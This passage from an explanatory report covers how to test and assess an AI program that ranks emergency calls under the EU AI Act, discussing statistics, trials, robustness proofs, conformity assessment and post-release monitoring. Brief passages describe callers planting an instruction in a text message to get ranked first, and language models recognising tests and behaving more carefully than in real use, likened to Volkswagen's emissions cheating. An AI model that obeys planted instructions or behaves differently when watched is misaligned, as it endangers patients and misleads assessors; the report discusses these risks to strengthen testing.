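| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A hospital can't safely use another hospital's alert threshold. If Michigan raised alerts only at Emory's threshold score of 37, it would catch well under 60% of cases.

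The last column shows how excluding patients can make a result look better. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. Counting them as missed would lower Michigan's share of cases caught from 60% to about 42%.

The model's alerts could also have affected the labels, because the study counted patients as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert could have prompted. The distortion is probably small, since sepsis rates didn't change after the hospitals introduced the new version. All four health systems had also tuned the model on their own patients first, so the study doesn't show how it performs without tuning.

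The ambulance company should therefore test in control rooms that supplied none of its training data, and report the results for each room separately. As with groups of callers, the full claim requires a full-sized sample from each room, but 299 calls without a failure would at least rule out a failure rate above 1% in that room.

### Testing the system together with its users

Even a highly accurate program may not help people who are free to ignore its advice. The classic example from ambulance dispatch is a Danish trial that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. During each emergency call, software estimated every second how likely it was that someone was in cardiac arrest. When it flagged a likely arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Among the 654 confirmed arrests that Blomberg and colleagues compared, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with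 alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

The software found 85.0% of cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, about the same as the 84.1% it had found in earlier tests on recordings. Dispatchers found 77.5% of the arrests in those calls. In the group that received alerts, dispatchers missed 22 arrests, all of which they would have caught if they had heeded every alert. They had some reason to hesitate, though, because more than four in five alerts were false.

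The trial could have missed a small benefit from the alerts. It compared only cardiac arrests that the software had already flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90% of those without help, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers had also planned the sample size to detect a ten-point gain, so the sample was too small to rule out a gain of two or three points.

A more recent Swedish trial had a somewhat better result on a different task. When several patients are waiting and one ambulance becomes free, a dispatcher must choose who gets it. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues studied 1,245 such situations in two regions (*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, 2026). In about half of them, dispatchers saw which patient a machine learning tool rated most at risk. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient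 whose vital signs were later found to be worst. The ambulance crews who measured the vital signs didn't know whether the dispatcher had used the tool.

Dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it, while random choices would have been right 55.7% of the time. The improvement was close to the five points the researchers had predicted from past data. But it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and they warn that rerunning the random procedure that filled in missing vital signs could change whether it is significant. They ended the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations. Some dispatchers also seem to have repeated the random draw when it hid the tool's advice.

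Dispatchers followed the tool in 80.9% of situations, and the researchers estimate that always following it would have raised the share of correct choices to 72.2%. The tool also displayed a confidence level. Its first choice was the sickest patient 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, but dispatchers followed it about equally often in both cases. If the ambulance company plans to reduce risk by marking uncertain rankings for human review, it would have to test whether call-takers treat the marked calls differently. The Swedish trial included only low-priority patients, so it provides no evidence about missed life-threatening calls.

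*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an assistant built on a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomised 103 clinicians instead of patients, because a clinician who had learned from the assistant couldn't forget its advice when treating the next patient. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the assistant, but neither the unadjusted nor the adjusted difference was statistically significant.

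The assistant improved clinical notes and treatment plans. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and rated 92% of them safe or mostly safe, yet clinicians fully followed only 19.5%. The experts considered the clinicians' decision to follow or ignore the advice unjustified in 72% of these cases. The trial covered 9,691 patients, but the researchers note that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions could require more than 100,000.

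A trial in a control room can't replace the test on recorded calls. Suppose the ambulance company randomly switches the program's ranking on or off for each call. If dispatchers miss 2% of life-threatening calls when working alone and 0.1% with the program, the company would need about 500 life-threatening calls in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. One service receives enough for both groups in ten weeks. If dispatchers overrule so many correct rankings that they still miss 1% with the program, the company would need about 2,300 such calls in each group, which would take eleven months to collect. Detecting the hoped-for fall in avoidable deaths would take about two years.

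After testing on recordings and before the trial, the company can have the program rank live calls without showing anyone the results. This would reveal downtime, slow responses and problems with live audio without affecting any patient, but it wouldn't show how call-takers react to the rankings. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed research on AI in dispatch and also called for real-world evaluation before routine use.

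### Looking for what a random sample misses

If a kind of emergency makes up one in 10,000 life-threatening calls, a random sample of 2,995 life-threatening calls has a 74% chance of containing no example of it, so the company has to search deliberately for failures on such calls.

The company can start by altering calls that the program ranked correctly, in ways that shouldn't change the ranking. It might add traffic noise, lower the sound quality, delete every twentieth word of the transcript or change the caller's name. If the call's ranking drops, the company has found a weakness without needing a doctor to label the call again. But the share of altered calls that the program ranks wrongly isn't its probability of failure in real use, because such noise may be more or less common in real calls and the artificial version may not resemble it.

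Experienced dispatchers can write scripts of rare scenarios for actors to perform, such as a child alone with an unconscious parent, or a whole family complaining of headaches because of carbon monoxide. A failure on one of these scripts proves that a problem exists. Handling 200 randomly chosen calls without a failure would show that the failure rate is below 1.5%, but passing 200 scripts doesn't show this because the dispatchers chose the scenarios.

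Hostile inputs are even harder to express as a rate. Some callers will learn which words get an ambulance faster. If the program uses a language model and accepts text messages, someone could include an instruction to rank their message first. The AI Act requires resilience against attempts to manipulate a system, and the usual test is to have specialists attack it. They can show that an attack works but can't prove that none exists, and real attackers will repeat whatever succeeds. The company can at least report how hard the testers tried, for example that five specialists with full access to the program found nothing in two weeks.

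Simulation lets the company produce unusual conditions in any quantity. Suppose 1% of life-threatening calls come over a badly broken connection. A random sample of 2,000 life-threatening calls would include only about 20 of these, and a program that failed on 2% of them would probably get through all 20. The company could instead artificially degrade half of the 2,000 recordings. This is importance sampling, which Kim and colleagues used on mathematics problems. The company must then weight each failure by how common that kind of call really is:

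estimated p = (1/n) × sum over all failures of (real share ÷ share in the test)

A failure on a broken connection counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and one on a clear line as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the program fails on 20 of the 1,000 degraded calls and on no clear ones, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.02 / 2,000 = 0.0002. Failures on broken connections alone would then account for a fifth of the permitted 0.001. If broken connections make up 3% of actual calls, that rises to three-fifths, so the company needs a good estimate of their share. It also needs the main test, because 1,000 calls on clear lines without a failure only support an upper limit of about 0.003 on the failure rate there.

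A formal proof of robustness covers every alteration within a defined range, not just a sample. For example, a very simple program might score a call as 3a + 2b, where a and b are two measurements, and put the call in the top category if the score exceeds 5. A call with a = 1.5 and b = 1 scores 6.5. If each measurement could be wrong by up to 0.2, the score could fall by at most 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 1, to 5.5, so no error of that size can move the call out of the top category.

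Verification software can do the same for neural networks by working out the lowest and highest values each unit could take, layer by layer. The simplest methods make these ranges wider than necessary at every layer, so for large networks the proof often fails even when the answer is stable. More exact methods are slow.

Randomised smoothing works for larger models. The developer runs the model many times on copies of an input with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and this answer has a probability of at least q, then no alteration smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(q) can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and q = 0.99, this limit is about 0.58. The developer has to estimate q by sampling, so the guarantee holds only at a stated confidence level. It also covers only the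 most common answer, not the answer from a single run.

These methods prove that small changes to the input won't change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. They also require a mathematical definition of a small change. A caller who says "he's gone grey" instead of "he can't breathe" may be describing the same emergency, but the two sentences can be very different as inputs to the program.

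### Systems built on general-purpose language models

Suppose the company builds its next version on another supplier's general-purpose language model. The model's answers to the same call can vary, so the company has to score them the way the control room will use them. Suppose also that for one in every hundred life-threatening calls, the program ranks the call too low in one run out of ten. If the company runs every test call ten times and scores the majority answer, it will find no failures. But if the control room runs the program once per call, the failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which uses up the whole limit.

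Small changes in wording can also change a model's advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and had them decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to the model in very similar words. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

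The experiment also shows the risk of testing a language model without its users. When the researchers entered the full scenarios themselves, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and participants who instead used search engines or their own knowledge did better. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message left out important information.

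Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without real users would have predicted this. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, but people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than real people and varied less. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so the gap may now be smaller. A provider should still check that exam scores or simulated callers predict results with real people before relying on them. The ambulance company should test on callers' own words instead of a doctor's tidy summary.

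The questions and answers in public benchmarks may also appear in the large parts of the internet that developers use to train language models, so a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Two signs of this are that the model does much better on old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty, and that it can complete a question word for word from its opening. The ambulance company has an advantage because its recordings are confidential, as long as it doesn't send them to a supplier that may train on them.

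The supplier may also update the model without notice, and the company's test results then describe an older version. The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the providers need to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The company could use this agreement to lock in a model version and require notice of changes.

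The company should also run a set of reference calls every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. If an update caused new errors on 1% of similar calls, 300 reference calls would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the company downloads the model and runs it itself, the model changes only when the company changes it.

Some language models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that a scenario looked artificial. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how safe it is in real use. Scripted emergencies are probably the easiest tests to recognise, because actors speak more clearly than frightened callers and tell more coherent stories.

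The company can reduce the risk that the model behaves differently in tests by using real recordings, in the same format and with the same instructions as in the control room. It can then compare the results with those from a silent run on live calls. A large difference would be a warning, though it could also come from ordinary differences between the two sets of calls. Reading the model's written reasoning may help too, but a model can react to a test without mentioning it.

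### Sandboxes and testing in real conditions

Trials with real callers can harm people, so the AI Act regulates them even before a system goes on sale. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that the Act generally exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Calling a product a "beta" doesn't exempt it from the Act.

One route is a regulatory sandbox under Article 57, in which an authority supervises the development and testing of an innovative system for a limited time. The authority and the provider agree on a plan that includes safeguards and can include trials with real users. Every member state must have at least one national sandbox operating by 2 August 2027, either its own or one set up jointly with other states. The EU's AI Office may run another for certain systems it supervises, including those whose provider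 also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

The European Commission published draft rules for sandboxes in December 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* reports that smaller companies would join free, while larger ones might pay. At the end, the authority would issue written proof of participation and prepare an exit report on what it learned.

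Under Article 57, authorities and notified bodies must take the exit report positively into account, which may speed up a later assessment, but the provider still has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act, though it remains liable for any harm. The ambulance company could use a sandbox to find out early whether an authority considers its limit of 0.001 and its sampling method reasonable. It shouldn't expect a binding answer, and the authority may have no figure of its own.

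The other route is testing outside a sandbox, under Article 60 of the EU AI Act. It was originally open only to Annex III systems, but the Digital Omnibus extended it to products under Section A of Annex I. The provider must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. A trial can therefore begin without anyone at the authority having examined its design.

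The provider must also register the test, have qualified people oversee it, and make sure users can disregard or reverse the system's output. It must report serious incidents and either reduce the danger immediately or stop the test. A call-taker can overrule a ranking before the ambulance leaves, but nobody can undo a delay, so the company would need someone to check low rankings during the trial.

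A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why. One ambulance service receives about 2,500 life-threatening calls in six months, enough to detect a fall in missed emergencies from 2% to 0.1%. Detecting a fall to 1% would take nearly the full year. Detecting a fall in deaths would take a two-year trial, which would exceed the limit unless the provider ran it in several services at once.

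Consent may be a bigger obstacle. *Article 61*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires people to give free and informed consent before they take part, except in certain law enforcement tests. Someone calling about a cardiac arrest can't stop to read an information sheet. An ethics authority allowed the Swedish researchers to inform patients by post afterwards, and they excluded 250 situations because at least one patient then declined. In Denmark, the researchers asked the dispatchers, rather than the callers, for consent.

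It isn't clear that either approach would satisfy Article 61. The company could argue that the dispatchers are the participants, but the test's outcome also affects the callers. A sandbox might allow more flexibility, because the authority and the provider agree on safeguards for each trial. Otherwise the company may have to rely on silent runs, which leave callers' treatment unchanged, and on simulated calls with real dispatchers.

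For cars, aircraft, machinery and other products in Section B of Annex I, member states may choose whether to allow such tests at all. If they do, the EU AI Act's *Article 60a* requires them to adopt a framework with a testing plan that the provider and the authority agree on, so the authority's silence doesn't count as approval. The framework must include most of the safeguards in Article 60, including consent, oversight and the time limit. It doesn't have to include the condition that users can reverse the system's decisions, perhaps because physical actions such as braking can't be reversed.

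## What evidence to demand and how to check it

After the tests, an assessor must read the provider's file and decide whether it justifies releasing the system. Depending on the system, the assessor works for the provider, a notified body or an authority. A careful customer will also want to read the file. The AI Act specifies which documents the file must contain, but not how strong their evidence must be.

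### What the file should contain

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation that every provider of a high-risk system must prepare. The provider must describe its testing procedures, the data it used and its metrics, including metrics for potentially discriminatory effects. It must explain why those metrics suit the system, and state the system's expected accuracy overall and for the specific groups on whom deployers will use it. The provider must include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

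If a company must hand over all its test reports, the assessor can see whether it failed nine tests before passing the tenth. If it did, the assessor should distrust the last result, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely.

Annex IV doesn't mention sample sizes, confidence bounds or the analysis of individual failures. But Article 11, part of which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reworded, requires the documentation to "demonstrate" that the system complies. An accuracy figure without the number of cases behind it demonstrates very little, so an assessor has good grounds to ask for more than the annex lists:

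| Subject | What Annex IV requires | What a sound file adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | The metrics, and why they suit the system | The acceptance criterion, with proof that it is older than the first test |
| Test data | The data's main characteristics | The origin of the cases, and the reason for every exclusion |
| Results | Logs, and signed and dated reports | The number of relevant cases, the failures and the upper confidence bound |
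| Groups | Accuracy for specific groups | The number of cases and the bound for each group |
| Failures | Foreseeable unintended outcomes | The cause of each failure in the test |
| Conclusion | A description of the risk management system | An argument that connects the evidence to the claim of safety |

The ambulance company could send its criterion to a customer or a notary before testing starts, because a date typed on a document doesn't prove when the company chose the criterion. The assessor could then compare the date the recipient got it with the first entry in the test logs.

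Excluding even a few calls can change the result of a test. Suppose the company reports no misses in 2,995 life-threatening calls but says in a footnote that it excluded another 30 because of poor sound. Three misses in about 3,000 calls would bring the miss rate to the limit, and the program could have missed all 30 of the excluded calls. The assessor should ask how the program ranked them.

Individual failures can reveal a problem even when the program passes the test. Suppose the test plan allows two misses in 6,294 calls and the program makes exactly two. If both callers described a stroke in the same regional dialect, and only 40 test calls were in that dialect, the program missed one in twenty of those calls. The file should explain what caused each failure, which other calls might fail for the same reason, and what the company changed. If the company changed the program, the test results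 apply to the older version.

Smaller companies may submit the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. Assessors may get more guidance from a planned European standard, prEN 18285. According to VDE, a German testing and certification organisation, it would set out the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence for each of the Act's requirements.

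### Assurance cases

A file can contain all of this and still leave the assessor to work out what it shows overall. An assurance case sets out the reasoning as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower supporting claims below it, and the evidence at the bottom. Annex IV doesn't require one, though engineers use them for nuclear plants and railways, and Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

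A short version for the ambulance program might look like this:

- The program is safe enough for the control rooms described in its intended purpose.
  - It wrongly downgrades at most one in 1,000 life-threatening calls.
    - Evidence: no misses in 2,995 such calls
    - Evidence: a comparison of the test calls with six months of control-room logs
    - Evidence: reviews by two doctors who didn't see the program's rankings
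  - It misses at most three in 1,000 life-threatening calls from any listed group of callers.
    - Evidence: no misses in 1,000 such calls from each group
  - Its false alarms don't cause dangerous delays for other patients.
    - Evidence: results on the usual mix of calls, and waiting times from a control-room trial
  - Dispatchers can take over when it is down.
    - Evidence: records of a drill

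For each claim, the assessor asks how it could be false even if its supporting evidence is true. The 2,995 calls, for instance, include only emergencies that the doctors recognised. If the doctors and the program both mistook a heart attack for indigestion, the test wouldn't count it as a miss. If other doctors reviewed a random sample of the remaining calls, they would probably not find such cases. Seven months of calls include about 297,000 that the first doctors considered less serious, and three hidden emergencies among them would be enough to reach the limit. It makes more sense to search hospital and death records for people who died soon after a call that the program ranked low.

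The assessor should also look for missing claims. This tree has no claim about callers who try to manipulate the ranking, although the Act requires resilience against such attempts.

An assurance case can also give false confidence, since the people who write it usually want approval. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft, with another company as independent adviser. In 2009 a public review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the fire hazard. Those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for about thirty years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. An assessor can reduce this risk by requiring the provider to list the best reasons for doubting each claim and answer them.

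### A file that looks good and should fail

Suppose the ambulance company submits a file that reports 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 calls. That figure covers every kind of call and every kind of error, so it doesn't show whether the program meets the company's criterion of missing at most 0.1% of life-threatening calls, even though the two figures appear to match.

The company drew the 10,000 calls at random, so only 100 were life-threatening. The program missed none of them, and its ten errors were all false alarms. If all ten had instead been missed emergencies, the accuracy in the file would still be 99.9%, but the program would have missed one life-threatening call in ten.

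With no misses in 100 calls, the upper confidence bound on the miss rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295, or 2.95%

This is about thirty times the criterion. At that rate, one service would miss about 148 life-threatening calls a year, leading to about 15 avoidable deaths. The company's limit is 0.5 deaths a year, and calls missed by dispatchers working alone lead to ten. The file therefore doesn't even show that the program is as good as the dispatchers. To show that its miss rate is no higher than their 2%, the program would have to handle 149 calls without a miss.

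The same file has quite good evidence on false alarms. There were ten in 9,900 other calls, which gives an upper bound on the rate of about 0.17%, or roughly 850 a year.

The assessor should reject the file but not conclude that the program is dangerous, because it may be excellent. The company could add 2,895 life-threatening calls to the first 100, as long as it hasn't changed the program and chooses the new calls soundly. It should also replace the accuracy figure on the first page with the two error rates and their bounds.

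### Who decides before release

For most Annex III systems, the provider is the only one who has to check the file before release. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the routes for these systems, and the Digital Omnibus has since revised the one for products:

| System | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as the ambulance program | The provider |
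| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Products under Section A of Annex I | Usually an outside body, under the product law |

If a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority carries it out instead of a notified body. Providers of biometric systems can't yet choose to assess themselves, because the only harmonised standard cited so far covers quality management.

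artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* page describes self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its own technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that its development process and post-market monitoring match that documentation. Annex VI doesn't require anyone to repeat a test, or the reviewer to be independent of the development team. The ambulance company could therefore approve the 99.9% file in good faith if nobody noticed how few of the calls were life-threatening. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guideline on conformity assessment that may help companies doing this for the first time.

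Notified bodies have much stronger powers, which the European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out. They assess the quality management system as well as the file, and can get full access to the training, validation and testing data where they need it. They can demand more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy them, they must run adequate tests themselves, "as appropriate". They can examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. If they find that the system doesn't comply, they must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. After approval, they audit the provider periodically and may test the system again.

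For products such as medical devices, the assessment follows the product law. Some of these laws have an assessor examine a sample product, while others concentrate on the manufacturer's quality system. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that AI needs both kinds of assessment, because a single inspection reveals little about a system that keeps learning or behaves unpredictably, and a well-run company can still produce a bad system. They warned that the Commission's draft of the Digital Omnibus would have added a check of the quality system but removed the assessor's explicit powers to see data and demand tests. The final text adds the check and keeps those powers.

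Jacobs and colleagues point out that EU law exempts most custom-made medical devices from outside assessment, even those in high-risk classes. As a result, AI in an exempt device doesn't count as high-risk under the product route, and the AI Act's testing duties don't apply to it.

If the company marketed the ambulance program as a tool for diagnosing cardiac arrest, the program might become a medical device. The Digital Omnibus requires providers of systems that are high-risk under both Annex I and Annex III to follow the product law's procedure, so an outside assessor could then have to examine the program.

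### What authorities can inspect

A market surveillance authority may be the first outsider to examine a self-assessed system, normally after its release. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, these authorities can get full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their work requires. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

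The general EU law on market surveillance also lets authorities inspect premises without notice and obtain products under a false identity. Article 74 allows them to use these powers remotely. An inspector who suspected that the ambulance program behaved better in official tests could, in principle, obtain a copy without revealing who wanted it.

The responsible authority depends on the system. Product regulators normally supervise AI in products, and financial supervisors cover AI in banks' regulated services. Anti-discrimination bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain the file through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. This could matter for recruitment software, because a labour inspector might not recognise a biased test set.

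Few of these authorities will have their own laboratories for AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 84* page, the Commission must therefore designate at least one Union AI testing support structure. Under the market surveillance law, such facilities test products at the authorities' request and develop new methods of analysis, and they must also give independent technical advice. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures* describes them as a way to strengthen the member states' capacities. They don't approve systems before release, but one of them could keep a confidential set of emergency calls and use it to test every ranking program that an authority wanted to investigate.

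### How many notified bodies there are

It is unclear how many notified bodies member states had designated for AI by late 2026. The Digital Omnibus gives no total, but it cites delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks as one difficulty in applying the Act. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries are behind in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies. A Commission document posted on IPEX, an information exchange for the EU's parliaments, lists planned guidelines on the designation procedure and the competences the bodies need.

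A total across all assessment bodies would also overstate the capacity available for any one system. Authorities designate each body for particular products or biometric uses and for particular technologies, such as image processing or generative AI. A body with expertise in medical images may not be allowed to assess a medical chatbot.

Assessment bodies already approved under product laws can start work without a separate AI designation if authorities have checked their independence and competence. A recital limits this interim power to 18 months from 27 July 2026, and the bodies must apply for AI designation by 28 January 2028. The high-risk rules for the products they assess start on 2 August 2028. If authorities take more than six months to process the applications, manufacturers could have few assessors to choose from when those rules start. But the article sets only the deadline for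 applying, so a body with a pending application may argue that it can continue.

The Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires of the systems it supervises, and must delegate the work to notified bodies. It can withdraw the delegation immediately if a body does the job badly, but it needs enough experts to notice. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's AI evaluation unit had 36 staff.

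### Outside testing or self-assessment

The case for self-assessment is partly practical. The provider knows its system and data best, can test every update without waiting for an appointment, and doesn't have to share recordings of patients with another organisation. According to a recital of the original Act, lawmakers also limited outside assessment of high-risk AI systems unrelated to products, at least for an initial phase, because product certifiers had little experience with their risks. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses later, but must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

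Providers also have reasons to be honest. A breach of their duties can cost them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and as Jacobs and colleagues note, completing a conformity assessment doesn't protect them against product liability claims. But these threats depend on someone discovering the problem. If the ambulance program missed 50 life-threatening calls a year instead of five, there might be four or five extra deaths in one region, and each could look like the result of an ordinary delay.

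The main argument for outside testing is that a provider testing its own product loses money if the product fails the test. With the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and Boeing made a flight control system considerably more powerful late in development without some of the responsible FAA officials knowing. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The comparison isn't exact, since aircraft certification is far more elaborate than anything in the AI Act. But the ambulance company doesn't even need the kind of outside approval that Boeing had to get from the FAA.

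Outside assessors have failed too. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years, and hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body assessing PIP, announced all eight of its visits in advance and didn't test the implants or inspect the company's purchase records, which might have exposed the fraud. French inspectors discovered it in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice later held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs that a device might not comply.

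PIP's fraud depended on making products that differed from the approved design. Someone assessing an AI system can check for this more easily, because every copy of a program should be identical and a computer can compare two copies in seconds. But a provider can replace the software overnight through an update, or submit test results from a different version. After the scandal, the EU made unannounced audits compulsory for medical devices. Annex VII of the AI Act requires only "periodic" audits, so a notified body that always announces its visits could repeat TÜV Rheinland's mistake without breaking that rule.

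Volkswagen cheated on official emissions tests by installing software in about 11 million diesel cars that detected test conditions and reduced pollution during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions in normal driving, in a study for a non-profit organisation. US regulators made the case public in 2015.

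A provider that knows which emergency calls an assessor will use can tune its program to them, much as Volkswagen tuned its cars to a known test. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model may behave differently in tests without anyone having intended it. In both cases, the assessor needs unpredictable tests that look like ordinary use. Independent researchers could rent a car to test it, but they would need an ambulance service's cooperation to test the program in a control room.

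Outside testing can work well if the tester keeps its own test data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs developers' facial recognition software on images that the developers can't see. In 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms, many of which wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often in some demographic groups than in others. Unlike the institute, notified bodies depend on fees from the companies whose systems they assess, and the provider can normally choose which body to hire. Jacobs and colleagues say scholars have criticised this conflict of interest. But Annex VII does bar providers from filing the same application with several bodies at once.

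Outside review is therefore much more useful if the assessor runs the system than if it only reads the file. The ambulance service can require this without waiting for the law to do so, by making its purchase conditional on a test with 299 of its own recordings of life-threatening calls, which the company has never seen. If the program missed 2% of such calls, this test would catch at least one miss 99.8% of the time. A test with no misses would only show that the miss rate is below 1%, so the service would still need the company's full test to support the claimed miss rate of one in 1,000.

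## What can be left until after release

While the ambulance company collects and reviews 2,995 life-threatening calls, dispatchers keep working alone, and their mistakes lead to ten avoidable deaths a year. The company might therefore propose a shorter test, an earlier release and closer monitoring afterwards.

Some problems appear only in use. Call-takers may grow careless after a year with the program, or a new street drug may produce symptoms that no test call contained. A provider has to monitor for these however long it tests beforehand. But a caller can die if the program misses a heart attack during monitoring, a risk that testing on recordings avoids.

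The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before release and monitor them afterward, so monitoring can't replace testing. But because the Act sets no figure for either, a provider could choose a lenient threshold for release and plan to tighten it later.

### When monitoring can replace some testing

This is reasonable only if people notice failures, can reverse the harm and can stop using the system quickly, and if the provider can start with few people. Exam marking and emergency dispatch are both high-risk uses under Annex III, but they meet these conditions to very different degrees:

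| Condition | Software that marks school exams | Software that ranks emergency calls |
|---|---|---|
| People notice failures | Mostly, if teachers re-mark a random sample | Often not, because a death after a slow response can look unavoidable |
| Harm is reversible | Usually, until a university or employer relies on the mark | Not if the patient dies |
| Use can stop quickly | Yes, teachers can mark by hand | Yes, if dispatchers stay in practice |
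| Exposure can start small | Yes, with one subject in one school | Yes, with one control room, though even one gets 5,000 life-threatening calls a year |

The exam company could probably release its software after a fairly short test if teachers re-marked 299 random papers before each set of results went out. That sample would almost certainly expose an error rate of 2%. Relying on complaints would be much worse, since students rarely complain about a mark that is too high. If universities award places within days based on the marks, the harm is no longer easy to reverse, so more of the testing has to come before release.

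The ambulance program meets only the last two conditions. A small initial rollout and an off switch limit how many people it can harm, but the switch doesn't help until someone notices a problem. The company should therefore complete its main test for missed emergencies before anyone relies on the rankings.

### How long a rise in failures can go unnoticed

At a p of 0.001, the service makes an average of five wrong downgrades a year. If p doubles, the average rises to ten. The actual number varies by chance, so the company needs an alarm level that normal variation seldom reaches.

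Suppose it investigates whenever it counts ten or more wrong downgrades in a year. If failures are independent, the count roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for the number of rare events in a fixed period. This rule would cause a false alarm in about 3% of years if p were still 0.001. If p had doubled, there would be only about a 54% chance of an alarm within a year, even if someone noticed every failure.

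If staff noticed only half the failures, the doubled program would produce five known failures a year, and an alarm set at ten would catch it just 3% of the time. The company can adjust the alarm level, watch for longer or combine data from several services:

| What the company counts | Alarm level | False alarms per period | Chance of catching a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures in one service, for a year | 10 | 3% | 54% |
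| Half the failures in one service, for a year | 6 | 4% | 38% |
| All failures in one service, for two years | 17 | 3% | 78% |
| All failures in twenty services, for three months | 36 | 2% | 98% |

Combining services works best, but in those three months the doubling would still cause 25 extra wrong downgrades across the twenty services and two or three extra avoidable deaths. The combined count can also miss a local problem, because if p doubled in only one of the twenty, the expected total would rise only from 25 to about 26.

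The failures are also hard to find. In one service, there are five wrong downgrades a year among roughly 495,000 calls in the lower categories. If doctors reviewed 1,000 of those calls at random every month, they would find a wrong downgrade about once every eight years. The company would do much better to compare its rankings with what ambulance crews and hospitals later found. It should set up that link before release, because an alarm is useless without an accurate count of failures.

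Monitoring is more useful against large failures. If p rose to 0.01, one service would reach ten wrong downgrades in about ten weeks, though on average one person would already have died avoidably. The company can get an even earlier warning from daily figures such as the share of calls in the top category or how often call-takers overrule the program. A sudden change in either is a good reason to check whether the program is missing emergencies, though it doesn't prove that it is.

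### Starting silently, then in stages

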